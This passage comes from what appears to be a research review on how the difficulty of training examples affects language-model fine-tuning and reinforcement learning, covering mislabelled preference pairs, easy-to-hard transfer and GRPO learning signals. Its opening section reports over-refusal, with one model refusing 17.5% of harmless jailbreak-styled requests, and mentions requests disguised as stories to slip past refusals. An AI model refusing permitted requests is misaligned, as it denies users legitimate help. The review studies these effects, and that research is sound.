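- The model often fails on it, for example by answering a harmful request in a large share of samples.
- The request is disguised, as in WildJailbreak's stories and roles.
- The request lies near the boundary between harmful and harmless. A question about how a poison works could come from a novelist or a poisoner.
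- Values conflict, as when someone asks whether to report a close friend's theft.
- The right response is hard to label, because judging it takes expert knowledge or because the two responses in a pair are almost equally good.

An example can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 disguised requests, 64 times each. It never answered 2,607 of them harmfully, and it answered only five harmfully every time. About half of the requests were therefore easy for this model, even though all of them were disguised.

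Near the boundary, a model can also fail by refusing harmless requests. The same model refused 17.5% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Making a model more cautious can therefore make harmful requests easier for it to handle correctly and harmless ones harder, but the harmful rate measures only the first effect.

A dilemma may have no agreed answer to count as a pass. Researchers can ask a judge to score the model's reasoning, but a low score may only mean that the model and the judge weigh values such as loyalty and honesty differently. A response that is hard to label is difficult for the people or models labelling it, but not necessarily for the model in training, which may know the answer to an expert question and still be marked wrong.

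These differences matter because the examples teach different things. Training on disguised requests can teach a model to recognise the request inside a story, but that skill is little help when two duties conflict and nothing is hidden. Near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, harmful examples push the model towards refusing and harmless ones push it towards answering. So if examples that are hard in one sense make refusal more robust, examples that are hard in another sense may have no effect or the opposite effect.

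### How mislabelled examples can pass for hard ones

A wrong label can make an easy example look hard. Suppose a preference pair has a polite, correct answer and a rude, useless one, and a scoring model gives it a reward gap of 2, for a validation loss of 0.13. If someone accidentally swapped the labels, the gap becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13. A pair with two equally good responses would have a gap near 0 and a loss near 0.69. When examples are ranked by loss, the hardest end may therefore contain many clear pairs with the wrong label, while the close calls are nearer the middle.

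Gao and colleagues found signs of this in individual examples. In one of the three pairs with the highest validation loss, the task was only to add punctuation. The preferred response added a long description of a ferry route, while the rejected one just supplied the punctuation. Pairs around the 60th percentile, by contrast, had correct labels but required skills such as arithmetic with large numbers.

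They also tested whether hard pairs made training worse because their labels were wrong, by swapping the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't help, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But the test can only rule out that most of those labels were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, swapping them all would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong.

Qi and colleagues' ranking is especially prone to this problem. They describe negative gaps as a sign of inverted preferences, but they select pairs by the raw value of the gap, so the pairs with the most negative gaps come first.

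Labels that suit one purpose can also be wrong for another. Kumar and colleagues checked two widely used preference datasets with an automatic judge. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label marked the safer of two responses even when both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, since annotators had often rejected them for being unhelpful. One such rejected response was a refusal to give out a senator's home address. A model that already refuses such requests would produce an answer close to the rejected response, so the pair would look hard by embedding margin. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840.

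Mislabelling can be much less common among hard examples when answers are easier to check. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples of the hardest tenth of their questions and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the hardest tenth. Preference data has no comparable answer key, so if hard pairs do harm in an experiment, the result is difficult to interpret unless someone has read a sample of the hardest ones.

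## Easy and hard training data in tasks with right answers

Researchers have tested the effect of difficulty most cleanly on tasks such as school arithmetic and image labelling, though these are very different from honesty. With an answer key, researchers can score responses unambiguously and check whether the hardest examples are labelled correctly. They can also compare models trained on easy and hard sets of equal size, using the same test. In alignment data, harder examples usually differ from easy ones in other ways too, such as topic or the quality of the responses.

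### Early results in favour of easy data

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, asked how well a model answers hard questions after seeing only easy ones. It measured this with the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies after training on easy or hard examples, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy without any examples. If a model scores 50% without examples, 60% after hard ones and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between 50% and 60%.

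The main experiments used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions: school science, high school and college science, trivia that requires combining facts, and school word problems. Easy data recovered between 72% and 100% of the gap, but some of these estimates are much more precise than others. For school science sorted by grade, the estimate was 96%, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. For trivia, it was 72%, with a margin of 93 points, which is too wide to rule out much.

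"Training" in these experiments mostly meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Eight examples raised accuracy on the word problems from 5% to 56%. A model can't learn arithmetic from eight examples, so it must already have had most of the skill. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, and do not claim that they teach new skills. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four datasets, but on the word problems, easy data recovered less of the gap.

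The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test. On college questions, examples for thirteen-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap, and examples for eight-year-olds recovered 57%. Model size made little difference. High school examples recovered close to 100% of the gap on college questions for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to write solutions to competition mathematics problems rated from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They trained on either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. On a test covering every level, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% after training on levels 1 to 3 and 35.4% after training on all five. The easy set contained fewer than half of the problems, so its smaller size may explain part of the difference.

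Sun and colleagues also trained evaluators, which are reward models that score solutions, on easy problems only. They had a model write many solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote by its evaluator score, which raised accuracy most on the hard problems. In programming, a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt each, and 10.7% when an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts. The researchers conclude that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to write them.

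Using the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning helped less on hard problems than on easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. Reinforcement learning on easy problems, with a reward that checked only the final answers, reached 14.1% on hard problems.

### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi and colleagues tested transfer between much finer levels of difficulty. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of models, then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions.

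The benefit of training usually shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test bins grew. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy questions but much worse on the harder half. On BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions than they had been before training.

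The school science questions and the GSM8K word problems were exceptions. On the science questions, training on almost any one bin made no difference to results on the others. On GSM8K, training on one bin carried over moderately well to the others for the Qwen models, but for the Llama models, training on most bins hardly carried over at all.

Model size did not change this pattern. Larger models were more accurate, but their gains did not spread further across difficulty levels. If stronger models learned best from harder examples, the most useful bins should have moved towards the hard end as models grew, but Kordi and colleagues describe no such shift.

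But the bins may differ in more than difficulty. BBH includes very different tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions and tracking objects as people swap them, and models find some much easier than others. Neighbouring bins therefore probably share more tasks than distant ones, so some of the fading may reflect a change of task. Some bins were also small, with only about 76 questions each in the dataset of puzzles in long stories. Kordi and colleagues set aside two other datasets because models did not seem to learn from bins of fewer than 55 questions.

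They suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer partly because they relied on human ratings of difficulty, which poorly predict what models find hard. But Hase and colleagues also sorted their questions by a model-based measure, the loss of four smaller models, and easy data still recovered most of the gap. The choice between human and model-based measures therefore can't fully explain the conflict. How difficulty was measured may still explain part of it, because four models give a rougher estimate than thousands do.

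The two studies also measured improvement from different baselines. Hase and colleagues started mainly from a model that had not learned to follow instructions, so almost any examples helped it a great deal. Kordi and colleagues started from models that had, and reported the change from that higher baseline. Suppose hard training raises accuracy from 80% to 81% and easy training raises it to 80.9%. The SGR is then 90%, but a chart of gains would show almost nothing. This may be why school science looks like a success in one study and a failure in the other. Both studies found that transfer weakens when the training and test data differ greatly in difficulty.

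The training method probably contributes too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones of the same kind. Every method except plain SFT, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved performance on the larger problems. Reinforcement learning worked best. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), reinforcement learning on easy online shopping tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard ones by 60.1 points.

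### Reinforcement learning on the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on only a tenth of the available problems and compared ways of choosing that tenth. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Its advantage is the difference from the group's average:

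$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a problem eight times, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% for a pass rate of 50%, and 34% for a pass rate of either 5% or 95%. So a hard problem has no advantage over an equally extreme easy one at the start. But as the model improves, the hard problem's pass rate moves towards 50%, while the easy problem's moves towards 100%. When Qwen3 4B trained on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, 34% of its updates had mixed results, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth.

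The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on GSM8K.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Medium | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for all four models, but randomly chosen problems came within five points every time. The main lesson is to avoid problems that the model already solves. The choice of problems mattered least for Llama, which started out much weaker on GSM8K and could still learn from the easiest ones.

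The evidence from out-of-distribution tests is very limited. Pikus and colleagues gave the Qwen3 4B models 15 questions from a much harder competition, with eight attempts at each. Training on the hardest problems raised the score from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is one extra question. *Chart-RL* (2026) gives somewhat better support for training on hard examples. Reinforcement learning on hard questions about charts improved results on every benchmark, while training on easy ones slightly lowered them.

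Pikus and colleagues also estimated difficulty on GSM8K from only five answers per problem. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a set of prompts that another study had called hard to learn from and found that the set grew from 74 to 228 prompts under a different rule for combining the samples.

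Training on problems that are too hard can also lower performance. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on competition problems from either levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% with the easier set and 18.7% with the full one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% and 36.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored nearly the same with both. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better even on level 5 problems after training on the easier set, which contained none. Training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easier set, gave worse results than training on the full set, so the amount of data does not explain the easier set's advantage.

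Although the two studies used different problems and measured difficulty differently (Yadav and colleagues by the dataset's own levels, Pikus and colleagues by pass rates), together they seem to suggest that easier problems are better for very small models and harder ones for larger models. Yadav and colleagues expect the trend to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they tested none that large.

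Mixing easy and hard examples may work better than using only one kind. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) kept the share of the hardest problems fixed and varied the rest of the training set. Including simple problems substantially improved accuracy on the hardest ones. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. Models trained on grade-school mathematics and models trained on very difficult mathematics had final scores within two points of each other, and a broader mixture generally did better than both.

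### Hard images and out-of-distribution tests

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of how difficulty affects OOD performance in models that process both images and text. Each model tried every training example eight times, and the example counted as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. The researchers then used SFT to train the models on easy, medium and hard sets of equal size. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model naming the object in a picture.

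| Training images | New images of the same kind | Artistic renditions | Photographs chosen to mislead models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +1.0 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Hard | +7.1 | −14.1 | −6.2 |

Hard and medium images look equally good on the ordinary test. Only the OOD tests in the last two columns reveal the damage.

A model with 3 billion parameters also lost accuracy on both out-of-distribution tests after training on hard images, by 9.3 and 5.0 points. The effects were much smaller in a second task, finding an object from a description. The smaller model lost more accuracy in that task, so model size had no consistent effect.

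Hard examples made up only 4% to 15% of the original training data, but leaving them out helped. The larger model's average out-of-distribution accuracy was 62.1% after supervised fine-tuning on only the easy and medium examples, compared with 57.6% after fine-tuning on all the examples and 59.5% after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Making 5% of the training images hard lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 3.7 points.

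Lu and colleagues offer an explanation that also fits the results of Pikus and colleagues. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. SFT trains the model to copy the given answer even then, and hard examples produced the largest updates. The hardest problems can therefore damage a model in SFT even if they are harmless in reinforcement learning.

Large updates are especially harmful when an example's labelled answer is wrong. The supplement to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* notes that hard examples tend to be more ambiguous or noisy. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a separate collection of difficult images. Two judges agreed that 35.6% of the sketches and other images from outside the original ImageNet dataset were mislabelled.

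Hard examples can help in out-of-distribution tests when the data is cleaner. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) fine-tuned a translation model to use the right technical terms. Replacing easy examples with the same number of hard ones raised accuracy from 78.7% to 89.9%. The gain was largest for translation into Russian, a language missing from the terminology data. The easy and hard examples passed the same quality checks. This suggests that bad labels caused some of the damage in the image experiments, although the tasks are too different to be sure.

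### The cost of labelling hard examples

Hard examples usually take more time or expertise to label, and people mislabel them more often. Hase and colleagues estimated how this affects the choice between easy and hard data by training simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 2 70B. They assumed that a hard example costs twice as much, so the same budget buys 40 easy examples or 20 hard ones. Under that assumption, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. The cost ratio is a rough guess, based on one dataset having 1,143 high school questions and 603 college ones.

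In a second experiment, hard examples were assumed to be mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data worked better than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since human experts score about 90% on one widely used set of exam questions and at most 72% on a graduate-level one.

Errors can be far more concentrated than this. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited programming tasks that come with automatic tests. Of the tasks a model never solved, 74% had tests that could reject a correct solution, often because they required something the instructions didn't mention. Of the tasks it sometimes solved, 20% had such tests. One task had looked extremely hard mostly because its instructions were missing a sentence. Adding that sentence raised the model's successes from zero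 to seven out of eight.

Expert-level questions have similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions. It could confirm only 668 without changes and corrected another 1,143. By contrast, the hardest GSM8K questions had very few wrong labels.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels matter in reinforcement learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, with measurable performance losses when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that results in most settings stayed close to those with clean labels until more than 30% of labels were wrong. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), a wrong label misleads the model only if the model sometimes produces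 that wrong answer. Otherwise, the label just wastes the example. In SFT, by contrast, the model learns to copy the wrong answer, even one it would never have produced itself.

### Skills and dispositions

Alignment training often has to bring out a disposition that the model already shows in some situations, whereas a model that fails a hard mathematics problem usually lacks the skill to solve it. For example, a model that answers a disguised harmful request can usually refuse, and does so when the request is blunt. The closest parallel may therefore be the experiments of Hase and colleagues, where a few easy examples brought out existing knowledge.

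In the WildJailbreak comparison, however, a model trained only on easy examples, which were blunt requests, still answered most disguised requests harmfully. Recognising a harmful request inside a story is partly a skill, and teaching it may require hard examples. Mathematics also has no equivalent of over-refusal, since getting more problems right is always an improvement.

Most of the tests in this section used harder or easier versions of the training task, or the same task with unfamiliar images. Aligned behaviour also has to carry over to different kinds of situation. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, training on small problems helped with larger ones, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. Going from refusing dangerous requests to admitting a mistake is probably a bigger change than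 seeing the same procedure in a different form.

Tasks with right answers may also be a poor substitute for open-ended ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the reverse did not hold. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and it levelled off when the reward came from a program that checks answers.

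Sun and colleagues' use of evaluators may be the most useful idea here for alignment. A reward model trained on clear cases of honesty or harm might also judge less clear ones, which would reduce the need for expensive labels. But its judgments would be harder to check, because many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, whereas Sun and colleagues had known answers to their hard problems.

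## Why the best difficulty depends on model strength and data size

Some experiments on tasks with right answers favoured easy training data and others favoured hard data. The number of training examples, which few of them varied, may explain part of the conflict. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), varied both the number of examples and their difficulty, and compared base models of different strengths.

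Liu and colleagues sorted each of three datasets by the length of its worked solutions, split it into thirds and used SFT to train a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on each third. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test for the first two datasets and on a broad set of exam questions for the third dataset.

| Training data | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
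| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath (200,000 examples) | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience (200,000 examples) | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

Even for one model, the best difficulty varied by dataset. The middle third by difficulty was clearly best for OpenR1-Math, while the easiest third was best for the other two datasets, though sometimes only barely.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on combinations of seven ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000, and eight training set sizes, from 1,000 examples to 128,000. They averaged the models' accuracy over three mathematics tests. For a fixed number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty and then fell. The peak moved towards harder examples as the training set grew, and the larger model benefited from a wider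 range of difficulties.

*ScaleDiff* (2025) offers some evidence that harder problems work better when the training set is large. With 192,000 SFT examples, it reports an average score of 56.6 after training on difficult problems, 53.3 after training on random ones and 45.1 after training on simple ones.

### Changing strength without changing size

The two models in the main experiment differed in both size and strength. To separate size from strength, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. A problem might give the number of calculators in one backpack, define the number in another as eight times as many, and continue through a chain of such relations. Difficulty is set by the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve the problem.

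They first trained one copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with 2 to 6 operations and another on problems with 2 to 8. These copies served as the weaker and stronger base models. They then fine-tuned both on problems of various difficulties and tested them on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Four patterns emerged:

- At a given difficulty, more examples improved performance until the gains levelled off.
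- With a given number of examples, an intermediate difficulty worked best.
- The best difficulty rose as the number of examples grew.
- The best difficulty was higher for the stronger base model.

The last result is unusually clean evidence about model strength because both copies had the same number of parameters. But difficulty was measured by counting operations, a fixed scale for both copies, so the result doesn't show that the stronger copy learned best when it failed more often. The tests also covered only harder versions of the same kind of task, not different kinds of situation.

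### Two gaps that pull in opposite directions

Liu and colleagues explain these patterns with the generalization gap (on new examples of the same kind) and the extrapolation gap (on a test unlike the training data). They observed both by scoring each difficulty level separately.

After training on problems with 6 operations, the stronger copy improved on easy problems but got worse on hard ones, which is a large extrapolation gap. After training on a small number of very hard problems, it got worse at every level, including the one it had trained on. Its training loss had stopped falling, so it had fitted the training examples without learning to solve new ones. With more examples, training on hard problems began to help on hard tests.

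The theoretical part of the argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. It treats the model before and after fine-tuning as two probability distributions over parameters, $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$, because chance events in training could have produced different parameters. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

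$$L_{\text{test}} \le \hat L_{\text{train}} + C\sqrt{\frac{K + r}{2n-1}} + C\,T$$

The terms are these:

- $L_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on the test distribution, $\hat L_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $C$ is the largest loss possible on one example.
- The square root limits the generalization gap. Inside it, $K$ is the KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{after}}$ from $\pi_{\text{before}}$, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its starting point. The remainder, $r = 8 + 2.5\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)$, matters little when $n$ is large.
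- The last term limits the extrapolation gap. $T$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the training and test distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it.

A stronger base model can shrink the square-root term because it already does much of what the hard examples require. Fine-tuning then has to change it less, so the KL divergence is smaller. Halving the divergence has about the same effect on this term as doubling the number of examples. The last term stays the same because it compares two sets of problems and doesn't depend on the model.

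On this reading, harder training data widens the first gap, because it requires a bigger change to the model, and narrows the second, because it is closer to the difficult part of the test. The best difficulty balances the two gaps. With more data or a stronger model, the first gap matters less, so the best difficulty is higher.

Liu and colleagues call their use of the bound "interpretive", since the theorem doesn't say that harder data must require a bigger change. The bound's last term also uses total variation, which measures only how much two distributions overlap and ignores how similar their problems are. The iGSM test gave equal weight to 19 levels of difficulty, so training data from any one level overlaps with a nineteenth of the test. The distance is therefore 18/19 whether the training problems have 6, 10 or 14 operations. The bound can't explain why these produced different results,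 so the case for the two gaps depends on the experiments.

Another of those experiments, on Dynamic Fine-Tuning, also fits the account. This variant of SFT gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. It was less sensitive to difficulty than ordinary SFT and did better when the examples were too hard for the size of the training set. With enough data, ordinary SFT did better.

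### A toy model of the trade-off

A toy model makes the trade-off easier to see. The formula is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let $d$ be the difficulty of the training examples, from 0 to 1, let $s$ be the strength of the model and let $n$ be the number of examples:

$$\text{total gap} = \frac{10d^2}{s\sqrt{n}} + (1-d)$$

The first part stands for the generalization gap, which grows with difficulty and shrinks with strength and data. The second stands for the extrapolation gap, which shrinks as the training examples get harder. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the best difficulty:

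$$\frac{20d}{s\sqrt{n}} - 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{s\sqrt{n}}{20}$$

This holds until $d$ reaches its maximum of 1. The table gives the total gap for three cases, with the smallest gap in each column in bold.

| Difficulty $d$ | Strength 1, 25 examples | Strength 1, 100 examples | Strength 1.5, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **0.875** | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | **0.750** | 0.667 |
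| 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.813 | **0.625** |

With 100 examples, raising the difficulty from 0.50 to 0.75 harms the weaker model and helps the stronger one. Researchers using the same model could also disagree if their datasets differed in size. In the first two columns, a difficulty of 0.25 works better than 0.50 with 25 examples but worse with 100.

Yet the two models with 100 examples do best at the same difficulty relative to their strength, since 0.50/1 and 0.75/1.5 are both 0.5. In this toy model, stronger models need harder examples only when difficulty is measured on a fixed scale. But more data raises the best difficulty even if the model stays the same.

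### Small models and long solutions

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used solution length as a proxy for difficulty, although in several datasets length correlates only weakly with how hard problems are for models. They got similar results when they measured difficulty by the base model's loss on the solution, or by how often a much larger model failed the problem. With the failure rate, the best range moved from 0–25% with little data to 25–50% with more. They also found the same trends with a Llama model and with science questions.

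But these measures don't fully separate difficulty from length, because problems with longer solutions also had higher failure rates. Longer solutions give the model more text to learn from. An 18,000-token solution contains as much text as 36 solutions of 500 tokens, so training sets with the same number of examples could contain very different amounts of text.

Other researchers have kept the problems the same and changed only the solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using either short or long solutions. The short solutions came from an ordinary model, and the long ones came from a reasoning model of the same size, which reconsiders its steps and checks its work. The table gives the Qwen2.5 models' average scores on five mathematics tests.

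| Parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The four Llama models showed the same crossover, somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Strength seems to matter as well as size, since training on long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone.

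This looks like an expertise reversal, but if a longer solution counts as more guidance, the direction is the opposite of what that effect predicts, since novices should benefit most from the long solutions. But these solutions also contain second thoughts and detours, so they may be closer to harder material than to a clearer explanation.

The table also omits the models' scores before training. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added those scores in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and found that training had made most of the models worse. Much of the crossover may therefore reflect which solutions harm the models less, rather than which improve them more.

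Kajitsuka and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 15 reasoning tasks where the small models had a lot to learn. Training on solutions helped consistently on ten of them, and only two of those ten showed the pattern of short solutions being better for the smallest models. When they compared solutions from a smaller and a larger teacher model instead, the pattern appeared in eight of eleven tasks. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

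In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models of various sizes on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions and compared their scores before and after training. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 50% to 45% with 8,000 examples but rose well above its starting score with 16,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 32,000 examples to get slightly above its starting score. The 0.5-billion-parameter version still scored only 11% after 220,000 examples, compared with 14% before training. As the two-gap account predicts, the stronger models needed less data before demanding examples started to help.

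Luo and colleagues instead argue that the Qwen models copied the style of the long solutions before learning to reason well, and that longer answers gave them more chances to make mistakes. After training on only 8,000 examples, the models reconsidered a step in about 75% of their answers, up from under 5%. On simple chains of arithmetic, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%.

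Errors can add up quickly over a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but through 60 steps only 55% of the time. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes per step, so it loses less accuracy when it writes longer solutions. This could produce a crossover even if the long solutions were no harder to learn from. The effect would matter little for refusals, which are usually short.

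Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five student models on solutions from eleven teacher models and found no simple rule for matching students to teachers by size or family. The best solutions tended to be moderately surprising to the student, meaning it gave their tokens a fairly low probability but still ranked them above most alternatives.

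### Pass rates and the signal in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward avoids the problem of length, because a problem's difficulty for the current model is its pass rate $p$. The size of the learning signal also follows from $p$. Let $u(y)$ be the change in the model's parameters that would make answer $y$ more likely. GRPO, the method described earlier, weights this change by the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. In a large group, that average is close to $p$.

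A right answer occurs with probability $p$ and has an advantage of $1-p$. A wrong one occurs with probability $1-p$ and has an advantage of $-p$. If $\bar u_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average changes for right and wrong answers, the average update is

$$p(1-p)\,\bar u_{\text{right}} - (1-p)p\,\bar u_{\text{wrong}} = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar u_{\text{right}} - \bar u_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

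The update therefore moves the model away from its wrong answers and towards its right ones, with a strength proportional to $p(1-p)$. The strength is 0 when the model always fails or always succeeds, and greatest when it succeeds half the time. The table also shows how often a group of eight answers provides no training signal because all of them are right or all are wrong.

| Pass rate | $p(1-p)$ | Share of the maximum | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
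|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 4% | 92% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 19% | 66% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 64% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 1% |

A weak model that solves a problem 5% of the time gets less than a fifth as much signal from it as a stronger model that solves it half the time. The difference is smaller in versions of GRPO that divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* that the signal in these versions scales with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the weak model would get 44% as much as the stronger one.

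In the Rasch model, an AI model passes a problem 50% of the time when the problem's difficulty equals the AI model's ability. The best failure rate stays at 50% as the AI model gets stronger, so the most useful problems get harder. The 85 percent rule works the same way, except that the best failure rate is about 15%.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by measuring pass rates throughout training and keeping only problems whose rates fell in a middle range. Compared with unfiltered GRPO, this raised average scores on five mathematics tests by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains were similar at both sizes when difficulty was adjusted to each model, but two sizes are too few to establish a pattern.

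*ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used $p(1-p)$ to choose examples for SFT, where the derivation doesn't apply because the model copies a given answer. On the GSM8K word problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the selected examples scored only 0.1 points higher than one trained on random examples when each used 10% of the data, but 4.6 points higher when each used 15%.

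The formula describes only the next update, and the model may still learn more from a hard problem over a whole training run. Bae and colleagues also calculate the distance from the starting model to the ideal one for a given problem, when a penalty of strength $\beta$ limits drift. They present $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ as a lower bound on this distance, but it is only an approximation for large $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, their exact formula gives a distance of 6.5 for a pass rate of 5%, 4.3 for 50% and 0.4 for 95%. The model therefore has the most left to learn from the hard problem, provided it sometimes solves it. This may be why the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for Pikus and colleagues.

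A model that almost never succeeds can't use that room to improve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained a very small model on synthetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty and counted a test problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, consistently increased the share of problems beyond the pretraining range that it solved. None of the four training sets increased the share solved within that range.

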